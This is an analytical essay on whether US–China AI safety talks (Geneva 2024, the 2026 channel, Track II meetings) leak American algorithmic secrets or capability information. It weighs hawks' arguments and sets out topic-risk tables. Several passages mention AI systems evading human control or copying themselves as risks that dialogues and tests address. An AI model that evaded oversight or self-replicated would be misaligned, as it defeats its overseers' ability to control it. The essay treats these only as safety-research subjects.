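# Does AI dialogue with China leak strategic insight? The security hawks' argument and the replies

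## Which talks between the United States and China are at issue?

For American security hawks, keeping the United States' lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI) matters more than cooperating with Beijing. Some of them argue that talking to China about AI safety gives away strategic knowledge. They worry that American participants will reveal how US companies build advanced AI systems, or how capable those systems are.

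Few of the talks at issue are between the governments. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and did not hold another dialogue on them until September 2026, when the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Scientists, former officials and think-tank staff from the two countries have meanwhile held a larger number of private conversations. In all of these meetings, "safety" covers risks ranging from terrorists using a model to design a biological weapon to a developer losing control of a model.

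### Tracks, weights and secrets

Diplomats sort such meetings by who is in the room. Track I means talks between governments, and Geneva is the obvious example.

Track 1.5 talks are unofficial, but some officials attend. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes one held on 25 August 2026, which the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted with the Asia Society, an American non-profit. About 40 people attended. The Chinese side included staff from government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities, and the American side included business figures such as John Thornton, who co-chairs the Asia Society's trustees. AI was one topic, alongside trade, healthcare and food security.

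Track II talks are between private experts. In March 2024, for example, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a list of things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

Two further terms, model weights and algorithmic secrets, describe what the United States might lose. Model weights are the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek puts its weights online for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer build a better model, or the same model with less computing power. For example, OpenAI did not publish how it trained its first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. That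 secret lost much of its value in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its own method, which gave similar results.

Model weights are too large to recite in a meeting, so their theft depends on how well companies guard their computers. But an algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence or two, and so may the fact that a laboratory has an unreleased system with a particular capability.

### Geneva, May 2024

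Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from the two governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House set a modest goal for the meeting, which was to exchange views on how each side understood those risks and planned to deal with them. The two delegations met behind closed doors on 14 May 2024.

The fullest public list of who came is American. Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, named two leaders for the US delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security policy at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. For China, Watson listed six bodies:

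- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet

Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports the American summary alongside one from the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The ministry agreed that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and said it took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" in the field. China had long objected to US export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced chips and the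 tools to make them.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives a much blunter account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that the United States sent leading technical experts, who outlined the areas of greatest shared risk, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips.

The accounts do not really conflict on the complaints, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry itself publicized. The word "diplomats" is harder to support, because it fits only two of the six bodies on Watson's list. The other four deal with science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Still, we can infer little about delegates from the names of their ministries. The Ministry of Industry could have sent an engineer or someone from its international office, and Watson named no individual on the Chinese side. On the American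 side she named only the two leaders, who both held policy posts, so her statement supports "leading technical experts" no better than "diplomats". McGuire was well placed to know who spoke, but he also uses Geneva as evidence for his argument that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get at American technology.

The part of McGuire's account most relevant to leaks is his description of what the Americans said. If he is right, they explained which dangers worried them most and heard little in return except grievances. But explaining which dangers worry you is very different from explaining how to build a model, and McGuire does not allege that anybody in Geneva gave away a method or described an unreleased system.

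The two public summaries run to a few paragraphs and contain no transcript, no examples that speakers used to illustrate a risk, and no record of informal questions. Neither the hawks nor the defenders of the talks can use them to show whether the Americans revealed anything of value. The best evidence would be what the Chinese delegates told their superiors afterwards, which is not public.

### From the nuclear statement to the Washington summit

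The only substantive agreement of the Biden years came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI systems, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even McGuire calls this sensible. It is also about as safe from leaks as an AI agreement can be, because a government can make the promise without describing its models.

After Donald Trump returned to office, the subject went quiet for a while. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, mostly to settle a trade truce, and the meeting led to no AI dialogue. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed at their next summit, in Beijing in May 2026, to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and that several former American officials welcomed the talks as a source of insight into China's own progress. Little followed over the summer. In September,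 Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wrote that details of the promised dialogue were still scant.

On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with the Chinese that weekend. Eight days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the dialogue had happened. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) described it as the first on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", wording that allows for the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and, as Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that bear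 on national security.

The venue is awkward for anyone who wants to keep safety apart from trade. McGuire wants an AI dialogue that excludes export controls. Kimmel, who is much friendlier to talks, also thinks export controls should stay in the economic channels that already handle them. But the two governments opened their AI dialogue inside such a channel. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

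Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The two sides did agree on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange due by November, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use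 it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### The round due in November 2026

The most detailed preview of the November round came from Chinese state media. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?") set out three possible lines of work. The two countries could agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control over a model. They could also settle the rules for reporting incidents and bring more countries into the discussion.

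The hawks' worry applies most to incident reporting. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to agree on which events they must report, how soon, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control is of little use without some facts about the model, and the more facts it contains, the more it reveals about what the model can do. How much an American official would have to disclose therefore depends on rules that nobody has published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

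In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller text of the report, published by ChinaTechNews.com under the same title (2026), makes clear that he meant tests of advanced models "before their release". That goes further than the White House's stated purpose for Geneva, an exchange of views about risk. The people who know most about testing methods also tend to know a good deal about unreleased models.

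Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific-rim leaders. The accounts of what they agreed on AI do not quite match:

- Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relayed.
- Bessent claimed more. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, which would extend the nuclear promise of 2024 a long way.
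- The Chinese state news agency's account, which Xiong (2026) edited as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, contains no such agreement. In it Xi asks for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

None of these accounts describes a working session of the new dialogue or names the officials who would have attended one. In October, China's Foreign Ministry declined to give a date or a level of attendance, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the China–US AI dialogue mechanism first meet?"). On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still reported that the next dialogue was set for that month. None of this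 reporting makes clear whether officials met separately before the end of November or, if they did, what they told each other. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The unofficial dialogues

Private experts have met far more often than officials. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which counted 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and "the West". The number between China and the United States alone may be smaller. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network at think tanks and universities, where experts from the two countries discuss shared dangers and possible responses.

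A small survey that Kimmel ran in 2026 gives some idea of the subjects. Seven former US officials with experience of government talks with China and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. They gave each topic a score from 1 to 5 for its value and another for the chance of real progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software, while the Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics with the highest combined scores were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; the risks from non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

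Thirteen people found through one man's contacts and their referrals are a weak sample, and they were rating an agenda for governments, not reporting what they had discussed in private. Still, nothing near the top of the list requires explaining how to train a better model. Biological and chemical threats are a harder case, because it is difficult to say how much a model would help an attacker without revealing something about the model's abilities.

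Who attends the talks may matter more than the agenda. Kimmel points out that much of the key expertise in both countries is outside government, in the leading AI companies, universities, safety organisations and think tanks. He wants officials to draw on that expertise and get closer to the Track II meetings. That would make the official talks better informed, but it would also bring them closer to people who might know an algorithmic secret. A diplomat working from a prepared brief very probably doesn't know one.

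## What have the security hawks claimed?

American security hawks have written far more about espionage than about diplomacy. People who think that AI talks leak secrets can point to four main sources: a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; the 2024 report of a commission that advises Congress on China; the work of a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party; and Chris McGuire's blunt article about the Geneva talks. These authors all want to stop China from getting American AI technology, but they mostly blame theft, investment and weak export controls. McGuire comes closest to blaming the talks themselves, but he supports holding them.

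### Secrets that fit into a conversation

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought it was plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would follow within a few years. Because he expected superintelligence to decide wars, he regarded the methods for building it as the United States' most important defence secrets. He thought the companies that held these secrets protected them no better than a start-up would.

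Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even more urgently than model weights. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have given a thief one good model without showing how to make a better one, whereas a stolen training method could be used for every later model. He also thought that developers were about to run out of internet text to train on, and that beyond this "data wall" extra computing power would stop helping. American companies were working on ways past it, such as having models learn by trial and error, and he hoped to keep those methods from China. He expected weights to matter much more once a model could do AI research by itself, because China could then use stolen copies to develop a successor.

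Aschenbrenner writes that many "key AI algorithmic secrets could be relayed in a short conversation". In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he adds that someone could explain the recipe for a model in a one-hour call.

Neither passage is about talks with China. The remark about short conversations comes from a comparison with trading firms such as Jane Street, whose employees could also wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies could keep their secrets, as those firms do. In the footnote, he responds to people who think stolen methods would be useless without practical experience. He says Chinese companies already know how to run a large training job, so they lack only the methods.

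Still, the claim applies to dialogue too, because a secret short enough to share in a phone call could also be shared during a coffee break at a Track II meeting. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. This "Chinchilla" result can be stated in one sentence, and in another chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner credits it with making training at least three times as efficient.

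He also uses an example from the Second World War to show how much a single fact can matter. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows down neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. With no American figure to check his against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a mistake that in Aschenbrenner's view doomed their project. Fermi's result would have shown them which of the two materials to pursue, though not how to build a bomb, and a careless remark to a German colleague could have revealed it.

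### What the secrets would be worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude (10^0.5, or a factor of about 3) each year. These gains multiply, so they reach a factor of 10 after two years and 100 after four. At that rate, if American companies kept two years' worth of methods to themselves, a Chinese company would need ten times as much computing power to build an equally good model. If the methods leaked, the effect would be the same as giving that company a data centre ten times as large.

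He guesses that American export controls make computing power about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. On these figures, a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the controls.

The arithmetic is correct but easy to misapply to talks. The factor of ten covers everything that American companies discover in two years and Chinese companies do not. No delegate knows all of that, and most single discoveries are probably worth much less than Chinchilla. The lead may also be shorter than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, whereas McGuire put China only eight months behind in 2026. If Chinese methods are eight months behind too, then at Aschenbrenner's rate all the secrets together are worth a factor of about 2, or 10^(0.5 × 8/12). Some of the gain also comes from better data, which saves computing power too,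 as the research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and a dataset is much too big to pass on in conversation.

Aschenbrenner predicted that Americans would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. It is hard to say whether he was right, because successful thefts are kept secret and a Chinese company that works out a method for itself ends up with the same result as one that stole it. DeepSeek's reasoning method, for instance, came out seven months after the essay and relied on the kind of trial-and-error learning that Aschenbrenner had hoped to keep from China. He expected the leaks to come from hacked accounts, poached employees and loose talk at parties in San Francisco, so if he was right, that is evidence that laboratories leak, but not that diplomats do.

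His remedies are also for laboratories. He thinks only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of a breakthrough, so the company could vet them, keep them apart from other staff and monitor them closely. At a later stage he wants data centres with no connection to the internet, researchers who work in rooms built for classified material, and regular attempts by the National Security Agency to break in. He doubts that any private company could hold off China's full effort, which is one reason he expects the government to take over the work, as he explains in *The Project*. Researchers under these rules would probably not be able to attend a Track II meeting in Beijing, though Aschenbrenner does not mention such meetings.

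### A treaty that would not hold

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of negotiating an international safety treaty with Beijing "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also want it first. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, either side would gain enormously by secretly breaking the treaty, and each would expect the other to try. He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a few extra would have made little difference. His objection would apply even if the negotiators revealed nothing.

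He also wants a deal eventually. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, he would offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on spreading the knowledge needed to build dangerous systems. He would make a similar offer to other countries, modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. American officials would have to talk to China to arrange the deal, so his disagreement with the supporters of dialogue is largely about timing and leverage.

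### The leaks that worry Congress

Congressional leaders appoint the twelve members of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In its best-known proposal on AI, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental task. The proposal appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the USCC's 2024 report. The government would sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies national priority. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters journalists Martina and Tong (2024) that China was racing towards AGI too. Anyone who believes in such a race has a reason to say little to the other side. But the recommendation is about money and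 procurement, and the Commission does not add that the United States should stop talking to China.

A less famous recommendation is closer to the leak argument. The Commission asked Congress to stop Chinese investors from holding board seats or information rights in strategic technology companies, because these give them "sensitive strategic information". This concern is about what people learn in meetings, without any theft, and a hawk could extend it to safety talks. The extension is weak because a director attends meetings year after year and has a right to see the company's plans, while a Chinese delegate at a safety dialogue sees only what the Americans choose to show or reveal by accident.

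In the same chapter, the Commission describes how China gets American technology through rented cloud computing and through open models, whose weights anyone can download. It makes a different complaint about the AI safety talks, which is that China had engaged only superficially and had shown little willingness to limit its military use of AI. As one example, the Commission noted that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American call for a promise that humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi made that promise three days before the report came out.

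The USCC is harsher about dialogue in general. Its *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* accuses Beijing of using the promise of talks on narrow subjects to derail the American policy of competition. The USCC worries that Washington will go easy on China to keep a dialogue going. In July 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which showed how that pressure might work.

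Commissioners who discussed the report with journalists seemed fairly relaxed about talks on AI. In Al Majalla's *What an even more hawkish China policy could look like*, Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, described them as a platform for raising concerns and putting forward what Americans consider best practice, although he added that "both sides are racing". In the same article, his colleague Michael Wessel blamed China for any breakdown in dialogue and hoped that renewed engagement would produce results. Schriver's remark is more telling because he mentioned sharing best practice as a use of the talks, whereas someone worried about leaks ought to be nervous about it. To explain how American companies make their models safe, an official may have to explain something about how they build them.

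The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party focuses on theft and access. In June 2025 its chairman, John Moolenaar, sent the Commerce Department an eight-part plan, which the committee summarised in *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). He wants companies to train all frontier (most advanced) models in the United States, so that the weights stay under American jurisdiction. He also wants to bar Chinese nationals from entering advanced AI data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) has a similar focus and warns that China could compromise the Chinese-made parts that American data centres rely on.

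Moolenaar's plan contains nothing about AI talks with China. One of the dangers he stresses, that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, is close to the subjects that Jay Kimmel's respondents thought most suitable for an official dialogue. The committee has also pressed American universities to end research partnerships with Chinese institutions, arguing that these help China's military. That argument is closer to the leak argument than complaints about theft are, because the American scientists share their knowledge willingly. Someone who objects to a joint laboratory might well object to a Track II meeting too, although a joint laboratory is meant to produce new technology and a meeting about safety usually has a more modest aim.

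### Talks as a way to get technology

McGuire, unlike the others, writes that Beijing sees safety dialogues "as an opportunity to increase its access to technology" that it needs to catch up. He could mean that Chinese delegates hope to learn something from the Americans, which would be the leak argument. He could also mean that Beijing hopes to trade cooperation on safety for looser export controls, in which case the technology would be chips.

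His evidence is mostly about chips. Besides the grievances aired in Geneva, he cites repeated statements by Chinese companies and leaders that export controls are the biggest constraint on their AI development. When he lists the ways China takes American AI technology, he names chip smuggling and distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it copies some of the other's abilities). He also refers to "other strategies" but does not say that talks are among them.

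McGuire does point towards leaks in one sentence, where he writes that the United States and China should not help each other develop advanced models, just as the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other develop nuclear weapons. Sharing a safety technique that also made models more capable might count as this kind of help, but he does not pursue the point.

His recommendation suggests that leaks are not his main concern. He would combine his safety-only talks with tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have reason to accept limits on AI, because it would fear American systems and expect the United States to catch it if it cheated. He rejects letting China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Moscow. He does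 not propose restricting who attends the talks or what American experts may say there about American models, as he presumably would if he thought they were giving away methods.

McGuire's plan is in tension with part of the leak argument. It works only if Beijing believes that the United States is far ahead and finds American AI frightening. Beijing has to learn this somehow, so the United States might want to reveal some of what its systems can do, though this reasoning gives it no cause to reveal how it built them.

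### The argument in full

None of these authors sets out the whole leak argument. A complete version would need something like the following premises:

1. American developers have unpublished knowledge that would help China build better AI or prepare for American AI.
2. Some of this knowledge is short enough to pass on in conversation.
3. Some of the Americans who attend AI safety talks have it.
4. A useful discussion of safety would lead them to reveal some of it, even if they tried not to.
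5. The Chinese participants would recognise its value and get it to people who could use it.
6. China would not soon have obtained it anyway, through theft, published research or its own work.
7. The harm would outweigh what the United States gains from the talks, including what it learns about China.

The conclusion is that the United States should avoid the talks or restrict them much more tightly.

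Aschenbrenner argues for premises 1 and 2, and his reply about practical experience supports part of premise 5. McGuire also helps support premise 5, if Beijing does enter the talks looking for technology. Neither defends premises 3 and 4, which concern what the delegates know and what they would reveal in a discussion of safety.

Aschenbrenner is an ally of the hawks, but one of his claims also weakens premise 6. He wrote in 2024 that anyone could pick up the secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through an office window. If so, China had little need for a meeting in Geneva to learn them. The leak argument would get stronger if the companies took his advice on security, because conversation would then be one of the few ways left to reach a secret.

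Hawks have other objections to the talks, which would stand even if American delegates said nothing about technology. They argue that Washington will make concessions in exchange for dialogue, above all on chips, and that Beijing negotiates in bad faith and would not keep its promises. These problems need different remedies from leaks. Keeping export controls off the agenda, for example, guards against concessions but does not stop an engineer from saying too much.

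A further objection is that talks will turn into binding limits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this case in *AI Dialogue with China* the week before the Beijing summit. It advised talking but signing nothing, and cited two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began to build freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and stayed in it while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects the same trouble with AI, because there is no equivalent of tonnage to measure and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. It still favours regular discussion, voluntary norms and channels for managing a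 crisis.

R Street comes close to contradicting the leak argument when it discusses who should attend. Like McGuire, it complains about the Chinese diplomats at the talks under Biden, and it also objects that Trump put the Treasury in charge of the American side. It thinks the earlier talks had little substance because no engineers or scientists took part, whereas anyone who feared leaks would prefer to keep the engineers away.

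## How could a conversation about AI safety reveal capabilities, and can that be prevented?

None of the hawks' main texts explains how discussing safety would give away American knowledge. The fullest explanation is in *Topics for track IIs* by Guest and Williams (2024), two researchers who see promise in dialogue and wanted to make it safer. They describe two ways talks could leak information. Talks could spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities, which they call proliferation. Talks could also reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's or developer's existing systems are, which they call unintended capabilities disclosure.

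### Safety methods that make models more useful

The standard example of proliferation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by reading a lot of it. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, or with instructions for a crime. The developer has the model write several answers to the same request and pays people to say which they prefer. A second model learns from those choices to predict how a person would score an answer. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

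When raters mark down dangerous answers, the model learns to refuse dangerous requests. Raters also mark down unclear or irrelevant answers, so the same training makes the model more helpful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Researchers call such a side benefit a capability externality.

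RLHF is no longer worth hiding, because its inventors published it in 2017 and Chinese developers use it too. The worry is about newer methods that are still secret and that, like RLHF, make models both safer and more capable.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives two other examples. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks gives developers a score to aim for, so it can also help them train that ability. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is mostly meant to show whether the model is safe. In a few cases it has also inspired designs that need less computing power, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

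Some of these methods are very short. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Safety testers need such tricks to find out the most a model can do. Developers want them to make their models more capable, and some now build this one into their reasoning models. This trick was never a secret, but an unpublished one like it would be the kind of secret that Aschenbrenner says someone could relay in a short conversation.

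### What a listener can infer

A participant can reveal capabilities without explaining a method. He might describe an unreleased system on purpose, believing that candour builds trust, or reveal it by accident. Guest and Williams give the example of a developer that has started red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) for one particular danger. A listener could reasonably suspect that the developer's models are close to posing that danger. He could draw a similar conclusion if a developer suddenly tightened its precautions, or if the Americans kept raising AI-designed bioweapons.

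If China learned from a safety dialogue that American AI was very good at cyber defence, it could invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in another area. If it learned that the AI running some piece of infrastructure was fragile, it would know what to target. And if it had been holding back because it was unsure what the United States could do, learning more might lead it to act more boldly.

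How much a listener learns depends on how unusual the behaviour is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese delegate thinks there is a 20% chance that an American laboratory's unreleased model can help someone make a bioweapon. He also thinks laboratories test for this ability 90% of the time if they have such a model and 30% of the time if they don't. An American then mentions that the laboratory runs the test.

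It helps to imagine 100 laboratories that look the same to the delegate. Twenty of them have the dangerous model, and 18 of those run the test. The other 80 do not have it, but 24 of them run the test anyway. That makes 42 laboratories that test, of which 18 have the dangerous model:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The delegate's estimate has more than doubled, although the American said nothing about the result of the test. If the American had said the laboratory did not test, the estimate would have dropped to about 3% (2 laboratories out of 58). The delegate learns something from an honest answer either way, so an American who wants to protect the information has to decline the question every time, even when the answer is harmless.

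Now suppose that every laboratory tests 90% of the time, whatever its model can do. Then 18 of the 20 dangerous laboratories test, and so do 72 of the other 80. Of the 90 laboratories that test, 18 are dangerous, or 20%. That is the same as the delegate's starting estimate, so disclosing a routine practice reveals nothing about what a laboratory's model can do.

By 2026 testing had become much more routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous". It also notes that several developers have said publicly that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A Chinese delegate should therefore learn little from hearing that a leading American company tests for this. He would learn more from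 an unpublished result, or from hearing about a test for a danger that nobody had yet discussed.

On the invented figures, a delegate who concluded that the laboratory had the dangerous model would be wrong more often than not. Guest and Williams worry that such exaggerated impressions could make the two countries race harder, but they think the effect of disclosure on racing is unclear, partly because formal models give conflicting results. They think the national security worry is better founded.

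### Dangers that do not depend on the topic

Guest and Williams consider only what might leak through the topics on the agenda. They leave out the possibility that attending a meeting makes people easier to spy on, which they say they would like someone else to study. Whatever the agenda, a researcher who travels to a dialogue shows a foreign intelligence service who he is and roughly what he knows, and probably brings a phone it could try to hack.

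People from the leading laboratories attend these dialogues. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report about a closed Track II meeting in Singapore in 2026, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. At the meeting, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, a model the company was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic refused. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and staff of the National Security Council were alarmed.

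This supports a part of the leak argument that the hawks neglect in their texts, which is that some of the Americans at these talks know valuable things. But it was an open request rather than espionage, and it failed. If it revealed anything, it was that Beijing probably wanted a capability it could not get elsewhere.

Beijing has similar fears about its own people. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 the Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might divulge confidential information about China's progress (summarised in Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*).

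RAND warns that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", even if they learned nothing about American systems. An army will not rely on a model that behaves unpredictably. If American advice made the model easier to control, the Chinese army might use it more widely, which would make China a stronger rival. If the model were still not safe enough, wider use could also set off a military crisis or an accident that spreads beyond China. American officials once refused to share nuclear-weapon locks with Pakistan for a similar reason.

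Whether the total danger rises depends on how much more the Chinese would use AI. To use invented numbers again, if advice halved the failure rate but tripled use, the number of failures would rise by 50%. RAND does not estimate either quantity. Its point is also a problem for any safety dialogue, since making Chinese AI safer is one of the main reasons to hold one. RAND accepts that even nontechnical topics could have this effect, but it still favours engagement.

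### Choosing the agenda

Guest and Williams's answer to the leak argument is that organisers can choose topics that are useful and unlikely to give much away. They sort topics under seven themes:

| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming; companies' overall safety frameworks | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data; news that a developer has adopted a new precaution |
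| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI; which risks it can handle alone | Which risks regulators should tackle most urgently; a government's plans for AI |
| International rules | Which risks need joint action; new institutions; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Evidence from experiments with unreleased systems |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI to third countries | Norms for publishing research; an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency | How developers secure their model weights |
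| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Possible accidents and misuse; published safety research | Problems seen in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety methods | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact; stopping them from seeking power; spotting abnormal behaviour | Methods that also make models more useful, such as better ways to give human feedback |
| Testing models | Standards for auditors; tests of whether a model could evade human control | Tests of offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons |

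Most of the lower-risk topics have something simple in common, which is that people can discuss them using public information.

To find out whether a model can help with a bioweapon, testers often try to make it better at doing so, through clever prompts or extra training. Anyone who explains the test may also be explaining how to get the weapon. Guest and Williams think it is safer to share tests of whether a model can evade human control, because a model that does so is much harder for China to aim at the United States. They still see risks. Tests of whether a model can copy itself and operate alone, for example, may help people build better AI agents. Some advice about testing also makes sense only for very capable models, so anyone who gives it implies that they have one.

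RAND draws a simpler and stricter line between technical and nontechnical topics. It suggests that the United States might avoid cooperating on technical matters and instead discuss risk management frameworks, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a government safety institute. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it and the United States had little practical experience with it.

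Discussion of incident reporting stays nontechnical only while the two governments are comparing rules. The alert system described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) would also need facts about particular models.

Other supporters of dialogue would accept more technical content than RAND would. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical best practices between delegations that include experts. They would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks.

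### Four areas of research

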